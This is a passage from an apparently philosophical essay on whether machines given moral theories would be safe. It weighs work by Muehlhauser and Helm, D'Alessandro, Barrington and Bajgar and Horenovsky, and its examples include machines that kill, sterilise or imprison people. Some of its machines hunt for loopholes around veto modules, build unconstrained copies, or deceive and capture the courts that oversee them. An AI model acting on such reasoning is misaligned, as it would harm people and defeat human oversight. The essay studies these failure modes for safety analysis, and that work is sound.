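A total count of violations is easier to write as an objective. Suppose a machine must minimise the number of killings, including its own, from now until the end of time. If it did nothing, the population would stay at 10 billion and people would commit 5 killings per 100,000 inhabitants each year, or 500,000 in total. Killing everyone today would add 10 billion killings but prevent all later ones. After 20,000 years, it would have prevented as many killings as it caused, and the machine would count another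 500,000 prevented every year after that.

The calculation depends on how violent people will be in future. If there were 50 million killings in the next hundred years and the number halved every century after that, people would commit only 100 million more killings in total, and killing 10 billion people to prevent them would make no sense. If the rate instead fell to a hundredth of its present level and stayed there, the machine would take two million years to prevent as many killings as it had committed, which is still a short time for something that acts until the end of time.

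The machine has better plans than killing everyone. It could sterilise people and leave them to live out their lives. If they had 40 years left on average, they would commit about 20 million killings before humanity died out, a five-hundredth of the 10 billion. Locking each person in a separate room would bring the number close to zero. The programmer could add rights to liberty and to have children, but would then have to decide how many imprisonments are as bad as one killing. Whatever the programmer decides, the machine will violate some people's rights whenever doing so lowers the weighted total. It is hard to say which plan would produce the lowest total, but leaving people free is unlikely to, because free people go on violating one another's rights.

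### A machine that limits only itself

A machine under a side constraint against killing must never kill anyone, no matter how many other killings that would prevent. This rules out exterminating people to save them from murder, but a machine whose only instruction is not to kill can comply forever by staying switched off. The world would then carry on as before. That is a better result than most theories get in these tests, but nobody would have a reason to build the machine.

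The Golem Genie could not stay idle, because it must enforce its principles on everyone. To enforce "nobody may kill", it has to stop other people from killing, and the natural way to compare plans is by how many killings each would leave. Enforcement therefore tends to turn a side constraint, which limits what each agent may do, back into a total to minimize. The programmer could require the genie to obey the rule while enforcing it, so that it could not kill murderers. The genie could still lock everyone in separate rooms unless another rule prevented that.

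Almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, as D'Alessandro (2024) points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. A machine that may never take such a chance cannot do a job such as delivering a parcel, because the van might hit someone. The programmer could instead permit any act whose risk falls below a threshold. D'Alessandro objects that any threshold would be arbitrary and would give no guidance when every option exceeds it. A machine that must kill either a thousand people or everyone should certainly kill the thousand, but both options exceed the threshold.

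### When rules conflict or run out

Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that rules can control a vastly powerful machine that takes its instructions literally. If two rules conflict, the machine must break one of them. Rules may also fail to cover a situation. For example, a rule against killing humans might not settle whether the machine may delete a digital copy of one. Even a single rule, such as one against harming humans, can be impossible to follow if every option, including doing nothing, harms someone.

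In the second part of his commentary for the IEET, the philosopher John Danaher discusses these objections and three more that Muehlhauser and Helm raise. One is that consistent rules can cause trouble when a machine applies them to one case after another. For example, a machine that must grant harmless requests and keep its promises might promise Ann the last seat on a flight one day and promise Ben the same seat the next.

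Another objection is that rules contain vague words, such as "harm". If harm means physical injury, the machine is forbidden to perform surgery but allowed to imprison people in comfort. If harm means leaving someone worse off than they might have been, giving Ann a job harms Ben, who also applied. A programmer who defines the word in advance has to settle all such cases, whereas a machine that learned the word from examples would raise different problems.

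The last objection concerns rules that stand outside the machine's goal. Suppose the goal is to make paperclips, and a separate program blocks any plan that involves killing. The program is an obstacle to the goal, so the machine will search for loopholes, far more effectively than a lawyer could, or build a second machine without the blocking program. If the programmer moves the rule into the goal by adding a penalty for each killing, the machine no longer gains by evading it. But the machine is then minimising a total again, and enough paperclips may outweigh a death.

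Danaher is less worried than Muehlhauser and Helm about dilemmas in which the machine must break a rule whatever it does. The machine might freeze, or some tie-breaking device might make it choose. He doesn't find either result morally troubling, because he thinks a true dilemma has no right answer, so neither choice would have been better. His argument is persuasive when the options are about equally bad. It doesn't help with the choice between killing a thousand people and killing everyone, which has an obvious right answer even though the rule "never kill" forbids both.

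Isaac Asimov's robot stories dramatised many of these problems. His First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The inaction clause makes the law much more than a side constraint. An unstoppable machine that followed it literally would have to keep people away from ladders, cigarettes and other people. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), some robots lack the clause, and a character explains the danger. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. The shortened law would permit this because the robot would only have allowed the man to die.

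Kant's theory uses one general test instead of a list of rules. An act is permissible only if the agent could will that everyone follow the principle behind it. Thomas Powers, whom Muehlhauser and Helm cite, considered how a machine might apply this test by checking its own principles for consistency. *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (Cox, 2015) argues that such principles are too ambiguous to program except in an ad hoc way.

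An optimiser that can choose how to describe its principles could make almost any action pass Kant's test. "Kill whenever it is useful" fails, since nobody could pursue any purpose safely if everyone followed it, but "Kill if you are the only machine of your kind and need the matter for hedonium" may pass, because only one agent could ever act on it. The programmer would have to specify which descriptions are legitimate, which requires most of the moral judgement the test was supposed to provide.

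### Moral machines and safe machines

Better drafting might remove some of these faults, but D'Alessandro argues that a machine could follow a respectable moral theory perfectly and still be dangerous. He calls a machine morally aligned only if it has rules that can assess almost any act, those rules largely guide its behaviour, and they have a good claim to count as moral, though they need not be true. He calls a machine safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. He doesn't define "unduly", and concentrates on harms that everyone would consider undue, such as human extinction.

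A machine can be safe or ethical without being both. A dishonest, abusive chatbot is safe if it can talk only to a few researchers who know to ignore its insults. A utilitarian machine that sacrifices many human test subjects to maximise expected utility is unsafe, even though it may be following its moral theory correctly.

D'Alessandro would put safety first when the risks are catastrophic, at least until people know much more, because extinction cannot be reversed, as a precaution usually can. People also cannot be sure that they chose the right theory, that the machine acquired it properly, or that it is applying it correctly. If a supposedly moral machine proposes to end humanity, it is therefore at least as reasonable to suspect the machine as to doubt one's own judgement. And people certainly have an interest in surviving, even if there turn out to be no true moral principles.

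His final reason comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens. They understand humans very well and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams thought people would be right to resist out of something like loyalty to their own kind, which a strict utilitarian would call prejudice.

### From avoiding harm to ending births

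Strict rules forbid killing one innocent person even to save a million, so many philosophers now prefer moderate deontology, which holds that the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting, but not infinitely stronger. Killing one person to save one other is therefore wrong, but killing one to save a million may be permissible. D'Alessandro argues that this theory could lead a powerful machine to conclude that nobody should have children, even though its aversion to harm seems to make it well suited to such a machine.

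Every child will feel some pain and some pleasure. If causing pain harms someone and causing pleasure benefits them, parents both harm and benefit their children by creating them. Suppose a typical life contains 30 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, and harms count ten times as much as benefits. The weighted harms come to 100 and the benefits to 30, so creating the life is wrong even though it contains more pleasure than pain. The philosopher David Benatar also concludes that people should not have children, but he relies on the claim that most lives are very bad. D'Alessandro's argument requires only the weaker claim that the good in a typical life does not vastly exceed the bad.

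One possible repair is to count harms only twice as much as benefits. The weighted harms then come to 20, and having the child is permissible. D'Alessandro replies that the closer the two weights get, the more the theory looks like one that simply seeks good outcomes. He doubts there is a principled way to choose the ratio. A deontologist might do better to reject the idea that parents inflict every harm their child later suffers. If a man has toothache at forty, most people would not say that his mother harmed him by giving birth to him.

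Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill derive an even stronger conclusion, that people ought to do as little as possible. Suppose you stop a stranger to ask the way, and the delay changes when she later conceives. She has a different child from the one she would have had, so you are partly responsible for everything this child suffers and for any harm it does. You are partly responsible for the benefits too, but these probably don't exceed the harms by enough to justify causing them. If you had stayed at home, another child would have suffered instead, but you would only have allowed it, and many deontologists think that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

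Mogensen and MacAskill aim to press deontologists to revise their theories, not to persuade anyone to stay at home. D'Alessandro endorses a reply by Charlotte Unruh, who argues that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act does not raise anyone's risk of harm in advance. This reply answers the argument for doing nothing, but not the argument against having children, which does not rely on the difference between causing and allowing harm.

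A machine that objects to births might simply refuse to assist with them. D'Alessandro accepts that a machine whose duties concern only its own conduct presumably would not kill people to stop them having children, but he thinks it could become dangerous in other ways.

The machine might expect people to use it later to settle other galaxies or create digital minds. Some philosophers hold that an agent should violate a few people's rights now if that is the only way to avoid violating many more people's rights later. A machine that agreed might kill or disable 10^10 people to avoid helping to create 10^23 or even 10^38. If its theory forbade it from doing any wrong, it would look for permitted methods, which might include painless sterilisation. W. D. Ross's theory, which weighs several basic duties against each other, could also support drastic action, because the duty not to create far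 more people who will suffer might outweigh the strong duty not to harm existing people.

An ordinary machine's future conduct is a greater danger than the Golem Genie's, because its owners could modify it or replace it with a more obedient version. An unstoppable machine could refuse to help and leave people alone, since nobody can make it do what it considers wrong. But the genie is dangerous because it has to enforce its theory. If the theory implies that having children is wrong, the genie will stop people from having them.

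Even without orders to enforce anything, a machine that takes a duty seriously may prefer a world in which others also follow it. It might then try to persuade people not to have children, and hardly any moral theory forbids such persuasion. D'Alessandro notes that it might need to convince only a small group of leaders who could persuade or coerce everyone else. He thinks the resulting extinction would be a tragedy even if people chose it, because a highly motivated and perhaps superhumanly persuasive machine would have led them to it. He compares it to suicide influenced by mental illness or social pressure. The machine could also acquire much of what people need to live and refuse to sell it at prices low enough for them to raise families.

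### Consent, numbers and ownership

D'Alessandro also examines contractualism. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People would presumably reject a principle requiring their own extinction. But a machine that was certain of its moral views might regard everyone who disagreed as unreasonable, and then their rejection would not count.

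Contractualists can also argue against births on the grounds of consent. If it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent, parents seem to wrong their children, who could not consent to coming into existence. Remaining childless wrongs no one, because people who never exist have no rights to violate. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns found no obvious objection to voluntary human extinction under Scanlon's contractualist theory. A contractualist could still answer that people who want children have a very reasonable objection to a principle that forbids them. Whether that objection succeeds depends on how the machine decides what is reasonable.

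Some deontologists deny that numbers matter. John Taurek argued that each person suffers only their own harm, so nobody suffers the combined harm of ten deaths. On this view, there is no more moral reason to save ten people than to save one. Philosophers who share it disagree about what to do when they can save only one of two groups. Some would save the larger group anyway, others would toss a fair coin or one weighted by the size of each group, and others would save whichever group they liked.

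Suppose a machine must choose between human extinction and the death of half the population. D'Alessandro calculates that deciding by a weighted coin gives a one-in-three chance of extinction, while a fair coin gives a one-in-two chance. If the machine faced ten such choices and used the weighted coin each time, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. A rule to save the larger group avoids this, but it applies only when both options involve the same kind of harm, so it does not stop the machine from valuing something else more than human lives.

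Libertarian deontology, which starts from self-ownership, may avoid the argument against births. Parents inevitably expose a child to harm, but it is less obvious that they *use* the child in a way that violates its rights. Some libertarians think they do. But the theory can permit great harm through legitimate ownership, as when a monopolist acquires the whole supply of something vital. A machine with superpower could claim every unowned star before anyone else reached it, without taking anyone's property.

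### Duties that rank before value

Unlike D'Alessandro, Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that absolute prohibitions could make powerful machines considerably safer. He leaves aside whether they are morally correct. His first reason is that people should distrust any machine that favours mass murder. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that people would really want a mass killing, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that the machine has a faulty goal that favours it. If the machine favours the killing, a faulty goal is about 10,000 times as likely to be the reason as people really wanting it. A ban on mass killing will therefore almost always prevent a mistake.

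A ban can also protect people from a machine that is right about value. Barrington's example is a machine that could replace a hundred people with a million super-beneficiaries, each ten times happier. The programmer could try to prevent this by giving the machine the false belief that no number of super-beneficiaries is worth as much as some group of humans. But a capable machine would draw further conclusions from that belief, and might infer that human DNA is what makes people valuable and replace them with a huge number of creatures that have human DNA but no feelings. A machine with a duty not to kill doesn't need the false belief, because it can conclude that the replacement would be better and still refuse to carry it out.

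Barrington gives every act two scores. Its deontic weight measures how far the machine upholds its duties, and its value measures how good the consequences are. The machine compares deontic weight first and looks at value only to break ties, so no number of cured headaches could justify a killing. Applied strictly, this rule would paralyse the machine, because two acts almost never carry exactly the same risk of killing someone. Barrington therefore rounds the expected deontic weight before comparing acts.

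Suppose each killing has a weight of −1 and the machine rounds to the nearest tenth.

| Act | Expected killings | Rounded weight |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to a supermarket, with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone | 0.0000001 | 0 |
| Take a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Give a headache pill that kills half the people who take it | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Take a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people | 1,000 | −1,000 |

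The machine may drive to the supermarket if the trip is worth the small risk. It must not give the pill, because it could instead do nothing, and doing nothing has a weight of zero. The table also shows why Barrington rounds the expected number of killings rather than the probability. If the machine ignored every one-in-a-million chance, it would treat a small risk to one person the same as that risk to a billion people when considering its duties.

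Rounding also answers D'Alessandro's objection about cases where every option breaks the rule. A machine that must kill either a thousand people or everyone compares −1,000 with −10 billion and kills the thousand. If two options carry nearly the same risk, they usually round to the same figure, and the machine can choose the one with better consequences.

Barrington shows that a machine of this kind does not maximise expected value. In the example, a man called Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and he knows that exactly one chamber contains a bullet. If the bullet is in chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save many other people. If it is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger will frighten her and save nobody. If a 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero and enough lives are at stake, Ronnie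 should pull the trigger.

If Ronnie knew the bullet was in chamber 1, however, he would have a duty not to pull the trigger. If he knew it was elsewhere, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. So he should refrain in either case, yet pull the trigger when he doesn't know where the bullet is. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you ought to do something whether or not a given fact is true, you ought to do it even when you don't know if the fact is true. Anything that maximises expected value obeys the principle.

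Barrington accepts the violation because the arguments for maximising expected value show that agents who don't do so sometimes end up with worse outcomes than they could have had, and a believer in absolute duties doesn't think that only outcomes matter. He also denies that experience would train the duties out of a machine, provided its designers reward it for acting rightly and not just for good results. They would have to punish it for giving the dangerous headache pill even when the patient recovered.

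However, if Ronnie could look into the revolver first, he would have a reason not to, because looking would make him refuse to fire in the one case where firing saves lives. A machine with the same rule could sometimes achieve more by avoiding information about whom its actions would kill, and that is a bad habit for such a powerful machine to have.

### What rounding leaves unsolved

Barrington says that context determines how coarsely the machine should round, but gives no formula. An optimiser will exploit any leeway that rounding allows. If it rounds probabilities to the nearest tenth, a 4.9% chance of killing someone becomes zero, so it can accept that risk every time there is something to gain.

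Barrington notices a version of this problem, in which a machine could divide one certain killing into many small acts, each with a risk that rounds to zero. He suggests making the rounding finer as the machine takes more risks, so that earlier acts reduce what it may do later. If the machine acts for ever, this could again leave it unable to act. With a lifetime allowance of 0.05 expected killings and a one-in-a-million risk per act, it would use up the allowance after 50,000 acts. Renewing the allowance every year would keep the machine working but would permit unlimited deaths in the long run.

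Barrington also does not specify which of the machine's acts the deontic weight should cover. If it covers all of the machine's future conduct, killing one person now scores better than killing five later, so the machine would kill to prevent its own later killings, as D'Alessandro feared. Counting only the present act and past risks would avoid this.

Barrington acknowledges that the prohibition must also cover everything it is meant to forbid. He warns that a machine forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

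Even a perfect ban on killing leaves the machine free to pursue some other goal. Suppose that ten people live in the universe of 100 units and the machine wants to maximise pleasure. It leaves those ten alone and turns the other 90 units into tiny minds, for a total of 905 units of pleasure instead of the 1,000 it would get by converting everything. But it has no duty to help people have children. If it can discourage births without breaking a rule, it can wait until the last person dies and then convert the remaining 10 units, so the ban would only delay human extinction by one lifetime.

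### Human rights as limits

A longer list of rights might close some of these gaps. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that all AI systems respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference. These include the rights to life, security and property, and freedom from torture. They leave out positive rights, such as a right to education, because requiring every machine to provide schooling makes little sense. The European Convention on Human Rights, which they recommend as a source, also includes a right to found a family. That right would rule out forced sterilisation, but not a campaign to persuade people not to have children.

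Bajgar and Horenovsky choose these rights because countries with very different traditions already protect many of them, not because they claim the rights express the true morality. To avoid defining each right in advance, they let a system of courts settle what the rights mean. A machine's behaviour respects human rights if the courts would judge that it does, so the machine has to learn to predict their rulings. This gives "harm" a much richer meaning than a programmer could write down, because judges have spent centuries on hard cases. Most rights can also give way to other rights or public interests, and a machine could learn how courts balance them.

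Like Barrington, they accept that a machine must tolerate some risk. They suggest barring the machine from acting when the risk exceeds an extremely low threshold, and using a penalty to discourage smaller risks. They compare this to road traffic. In 2018, American drivers killed about one person for every 7,400 registered vehicles, and society tolerated it.

The penalty must be large enough that success at the machine's main task can never outweigh a serious risk to someone's rights. If 100 is the highest reward it can earn and people will tolerate at most a 0.1% chance of a violation, the penalty should be 100/0.001, or 100,000. A plan with a 0.1% risk then has an expected penalty of 100, which cancels even the highest reward. (The paper describes the divisor as the probability that the machine will *respect* the right, but the formula works only if it is the highest tolerable probability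 of a violation.)

This method requires an upper limit on the reward, and imposing one can distort the goal. Bajgar and Horenovsky imagine an owner who wants as many happy descendants as possible and prefers a 25% chance of 1,000 to a 50% chance of 100. If the programmer caps the reward by scoring 100 descendants as 90 and 1,000 as 99, the 25% gamble is worth 24.75 and the 50% gamble is worth 45. The machine then chooses the 50% gamble, which its owner likes less.

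Bajgar and Horenovsky want the rights to be part of the machine's goal, because a machine that treated them as obstacles would try to trick whatever enforced them. This counts against one of Barrington's designs, in which one module proposes plans to maximise reward and another vetoes those that are too risky. Barrington expects the first module to learn that proposing forbidden acts is pointless, but it might instead learn to propose forbidden acts that the second module fails to recognise. His other design, which punishes risk directly during training, is less prone to this problem.

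Putting rights inside the goal creates a different problem. If the machine's objective depends on what judges would decide, it can score well by influencing the judges. It might deceive them, persuade them or help choose their successors until they approve of anything it does. Bajgar and Horenovsky consider this one of the main open problems with their proposal. They suggest giving judges AI assistants and allowing later courts to increase the penalty when they uncover an old deception. This might restrain a machine with rivals about as capable as itself, because it could not count on fooling every future court. The Golem Genie has no rivals, and nobody can stop it from controlling the courts for as long as they exist.

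## What a bad outcome shows

In most of the tests so far, a machine with a respectable moral theory killed people, rewired them or locked them up. One might conclude that the theories are false, or only that giving them to a machine would be dangerous. The second conclusion needs much less evidence.

### Danaher's version of the argument

In his commentary for the IEET, John Danaher treats Muehlhauser and Helm as replying to an optimist. The optimist claims that programmers could easily give a very capable machine the best available moral values or rules, and that a machine with them would not cause a disaster.

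Danaher's second IEET post sets out the reply to the claim that such a machine would be safe.

1. If the best available moral values or rules have disastrous implications when followed strictly, a vastly capable machine that follows them will probably bring about a world that realises those implications.
2. The best available values and rules do have at least one disastrous implication when followed strictly.
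3. Therefore, a machine with the best available morality is still likely to be disastrous.

The premise about machines assumes that the machine is superpowerful and literal, and critics dispute whether machines that learn their values would be literal. Even if they would be, the premise has a gap, because a theory can have a terrible implication that no optimiser would ever act on. Suppose a theory wrongly ranks one miserable world above another. The mistake is harmless if the machine can reach a much better world that the theory ranks above both.

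This gap bears on a question Danaher raises at the end of his commentary. Philosophers tend to reject a theory if it gives the wrong answer in any possible world. He says people who warn about AI set a similarly high standard when they treat disaster as a real threat unless someone can rule it out in every physically possible world. He sees a reason for this, since a vastly powerful machine might eventually be able to bring about any of those worlds. Critics find the standard fanciful, and he leaves the matter open.

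Requiring a theory to judge every possible world correctly seems too strict. An optimiser aims for the highest-scoring world it can reach, so a theory could misjudge most worlds and still be safe if it ranked a good one highest. Checking only the worlds that people consider likely would be too lenient, because the machine will choose the top world however improbable that world would have been without it.

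### How much a sample of theories can show

Danaher thinks the premise about theories is almost impossible to prove for every moral theory, including those nobody has thought of yet. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they cannot show it even for all existing theories, and they hope one family of desire theories will be an exception. They therefore examine a sample. Danaher thinks this is enough for their purpose, which is to make the optimist look naive.

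The strength of this evidence depends on whether the theories failed independently. Laplace's rule of succession roughly estimates the chance of another failure after *n* failures in *n* trials as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five failures out of five would give 6/7, or about 86%. But hedonistic, negative and preference utilitarianism all require the machine to maximize or minimize a total. If they failed for that shared reason, they may count as little more than one result, and one failure out of one gives only 67%. The sample is also weak evidence about virtue theories, because neither Muehlhauser and Helm nor the tests above cover in any detail how a machine would enforce one.

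A 67% chance of disaster is ample reason not to give the unstoppable machine an untested moral theory to enforce, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. But that risk doesn't refute the theory.

### Four explanations for a failed test

When enforcing a theory produces a universe that people recoil from, there are at least four possible explanations. The programmer may have misstated the theory. The theory may be false or incomplete. People's reaction may be mistaken. Or the problem may be maximising one thing everywhere and for ever. Several of these can be true at once.

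A good way to detect a misstatement of a theory is to show the outcome to the theory's most committed supporters. If they reject the outcome by the theory's own standards, and a better definition would prevent it, the programmer is to blame. For example, the universe of counters may contain no pleasure, so it is no evidence against hedonism.

A bad outcome gives more reason to doubt the theory itself when its supporters accept the wording and the outcome doesn't depend on exotic technology. Average utilitarianism fails in this way because it can favour adding a few people in torment over adding many very happy people. More careful definitions can't fix this. The example involves ordinary people, and a government that followed the theory would make the same mistake as a machine.

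Sometimes people would react badly to an outcome whether or not it was bad, so their reaction is a poor guide to whether it is. This is especially so if the reaction weakens once they picture the outcome accurately and the theory has strong support from elsewhere. Of the earlier cases, hedonium that feels pleasure is the best candidate for this kind of mistake, since people may wrongly picture it as boring. But it may not be one, because plenty of people picture it accurately and still recoil.

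If a moral idea works well for people with limited power, and the disaster no longer occurs when a programmer expresses the same idea in another form, then maximisation probably caused the disaster. For example, a programmer could express the right to life as an instruction to minimise the total number of killings or as an instruction not to kill. Both express the conviction that killing is wrong, but only the first gives the machine a reason to lock everyone in separate rooms.

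Each explanation calls for a different response. People can redraft a misstated theory, replace a false one, or build a machine that doesn't maximise. But if they decide that their reaction was mistaken, the natural next step is to let the machine proceed, and they could not stop it if they later changed their minds.

### Judgements about remote cases

Hedonists and their critics can agree on every detail of a universe of hedonium and still disagree about whether it is a disaster. The critics rely on an intuition about a world unlike any people have lived in, and it is hard to know how far to trust that intuition.

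Suppose you give hedonism a 50% chance of being true. You think there is a 95% chance that people would recoil from hedonium if hedonism were false, and an 80% chance if it were true, because they would picture it badly either way. By Bayes' theorem, learning that people recoil should lower your confidence in hedonism only to about 46%. The intuition may be very strong, but it is weak evidence because people would probably have it even if hedonism were true.

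The torment case, by contrast, is so simple that it would be surprising for nearly everyone to get it wrong if the average view were true. If the chance of that is 10% and the other figures stay the same, confidence in the average view should fall from 50% to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two equally strong reactions can deserve very different weight.

Very large numbers make intuitions less reliable. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, discusses psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for victims as their number grows. A fourth death in a murder spree feels much worse than one more death in a war that has already killed 1,984,723 people. Torres suggests breaking large numbers down, for example by writing "100,000 deaths" ten times instead of "a million deaths". Psychic numbing doesn't favour either side of the argument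 about hedonium, because 10^58 happy lives are at least as hard to grasp as eight billion deaths.

A critic can partly avoid the problem by making the case smaller. Suppose a machine proposes to painlessly kill one sleeping stranger and use the matter in his body to run a thousand blissful minds. If people still object, the size of the universe can't be the reason. The case also has a familiar kind of victim, although the minds are still strange.

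Muehlhauser and Helm also need less from intuition than a moral philosopher does. They ask whether a theory would produce a universe that people want, and someone's horror at a universe is fairly direct evidence that they don't want it. This holds whether or not there are moral truths. The evidence is imperfect because people can be wrong about what they want, and Muehlhauser and Helm later argue that this happens often.

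### Evidence from psychology

Muehlhauser and Helm turn to psychology and neuroscience because they think these may provide stronger evidence than stories about genies. They claim that human values are complex and that people have little direct knowledge of them.

Their main example is an experiment on "choice blindness" by Petter Johansson and colleagues. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, then received the photograph they had chosen and explained their choice. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, reports that the experimenter swapped the photographs in three of each person's fifteen trials, and that participants missed 308 of the 354 swaps, or 87%. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One participant who had chosen a solemn face praised the smile of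 the woman in the other photograph.

Other researchers have found similar behaviour with sounds, textures, tastes and smells, so the basic result has held up well, but the explanation has not. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. They asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer, and swapped each person's chosen picture in eight trials. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters later revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants identified 84%.

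Ten of the 41 participants never objected but later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. They seem to have known their own preferences and cooperated anyway. Participants' pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at unswapped ones, even when they said nothing.

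A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, gave less clear results. Participants objected to about 60% of the swaps but later identified only 43%, and they identified only 29% of those they had let pass. Their pupils still widened at the swaps they never mentioned. Both samples were small, and neither experiment used the sleight of hand that made the original trick convincing. Grassi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that people are blind to 87% of such swaps, but they don't show that people know their own preferences well.

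Muehlhauser and Helm also cite studies of split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres were disconnected. Researchers showed the word "walk" to one man's right hemisphere, and he got up and walked away. When they asked why, he answered with his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word, and said he wanted a drink from the fridge. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga took such cases to show that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that invents reasons for what a person does. These cases alone don't show that people with intact brains routinely do the same.

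Finally, they report that people's moral judgements change when they are near freshly baked bread, are exposed to a foul smell too faint to notice consciously, or feel clean. They cite three papers for these effects but no replications. Choice blindness and the split-brain findings have both been observed repeatedly, but neither shows how well people ordinarily know their own minds.

Muehlhauser and Helm cite studies in which the brain values things through several systems at once, and relative to a shifting reference point. Danaher doubts that this evidence strengthens the case against the optimist. It may show that people would struggle to write down their values, but the optimist wants to use the best available moral theory, which need not describe anyone's psychology. Complicated brains can also follow simple principles. Addition is simple, for example, even though the brain processes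 behind adding 7 and 5 are presumably complicated.

The evidence could even weaken the case, because if a faint smell can change a moral judgement, people should be less confident in their horror at hedonium. Muehlhauser and Helm can answer that this uncertainty is a reason not to give a machine a fixed theory, but they can't easily use the same evidence to show that any particular theory is false.

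### If hedonism were true

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers what follows if the horror is a mistake and hedonism is true. He is replying to the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who think a superintelligent machine could reason about ethics and would therefore give up a goal like making paperclips.

Häggström replies that this rescue works only if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and discovering it compels the agent to obey it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. But if it holds and the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, any superintelligence that people build will turn them into hedonium, whatever goal they tried to give it.

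If hedonism is true but machines are not compelled to obey it, the builders have to choose whether the machine's goal is what is best for humanity or what is best for the universe. Häggström calls this a momentous dilemma and does not say which they should choose. On these assumptions, a machine that killed everyone to make hedonium would have made no moral error, but the builders might still refuse to build it.

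Bostrom proposed a compromise, which Häggström quotes. People could keep the Milky Way and let the machine convert everything else, about a hundred billion galaxies. If all galaxies are equally useful, the hedonist would lose about one part in a hundred billion of the possible pleasure. A strict maximiser would reject this, because converting the Milky Way as well would produce more pleasure. Hedonists who would accept the compromise have some reason to blame maximisation, rather than their theory of value, for the disaster.

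D'Alessandro notes that Bostrom is inclined to keep this small preserve even if that is morally wrong, and that Bostrom admits he therefore doesn't always put morality first. The philosopher Dale Dorsey defends the general idea that morality is only one standard for judging an act. In his example, Andrea can support her struggling family only if she attends the local university, but her long-held plans depend on going to a college far away. Dorsey thinks she may be justified in leaving even though she is morally required to stay.

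Andrea puts her college plans ahead of a few relatives, whereas people who refused to let the universe be turned into hedonium would be giving up more pleasure than humanity has ever felt. But they would have to die to accept it, while Andrea would only have to change her plans.

A different reason to refuse is loyalty to humanity, which Bernard Williams thought would justify resisting the benevolent aliens he imagined. In D'Alessandro's reconstruction, Williams argues that if morality consisted only of impartial principles for all rational beings, people would have no moral grounds for resisting aliens who understood those principles better than humans do. Since resistance would be right, he concludes that morality must include something more.

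Bostrom considers acting immorally, while Williams thinks resistance is morally justified. If Williams is right, hedonism is incomplete. A utilitarian will deny that resistance is right and point out that people have used group loyalty to excuse a great deal of cruelty to outsiders. Williams's defenders can reply that people who refuse to die for hedonium aren't being cruel to any outsider, because the minds they prevent will never exist.

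In practice, D'Alessandro warned, nobody could be sure that the theory was true, that the machine had learned it, that it was applying the theory properly, and that its shortcuts were accurate when a full calculation was impossible. If each of these four conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding, there is about a 66% chance that all four hold. The remaining chance of a mistake, roughly one in three, should make even people willing to die for the true morality hesitate.

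### Whether extinction would be bad

So far, human extinction has mostly counted as a failed test. Torres surveys people's reasons for thinking it bad and finds that people disagree more than they might expect. Nearly everyone agrees that the process of going extinct is bad if it causes suffering or cuts lives short against people's will. The disagreement is mainly about whether the state of being extinct is bad.

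| View | A machine violently kills everyone | Everyone freely decides not to have children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: only the process can be bad | Very bad | Not bad |
| Further-loss: the state is bad as well | Very bad, with the lost future often counting for most | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist: the state is better than survival | The killing is very bad, but the empty world is an improvement | Good, or at least better than survival |

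Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. At the other extreme, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable, though he saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy.

Most of the earlier tests involved killing people against their will, which people who hold any of the three views condemn, apart from a few radicals. They disagree about the machine that persuades people to stop having children. D'Alessandro called the resulting extinction a tragedy, but Torres expects equivalence theorists to accept it if the machine used good arguments and no coercion. Equivalence theorists disagree about R. N. Smart's painless weapon. Those who follow the ancient philosopher Epicurus think death doesn't harm the person who dies, so they may find nothing wrong with an instant death that nobody saw coming.

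Hedonium raises another difficulty because some writers define "humanity" broadly. Torres quotes Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life". Under this definition, a machine could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. So two people can agree that human extinction would be terrible but disagree about whether a given machine has caused it.

### How much a small error could cost

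A theory might pass all these tests and still be slightly wrong. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that a future with only one serious flaw could lose most of its potential value.

They measure value on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for a "best feasible future", which is about as good as things could get if they went exceptionally well. A future scores below 0.5 if an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5.

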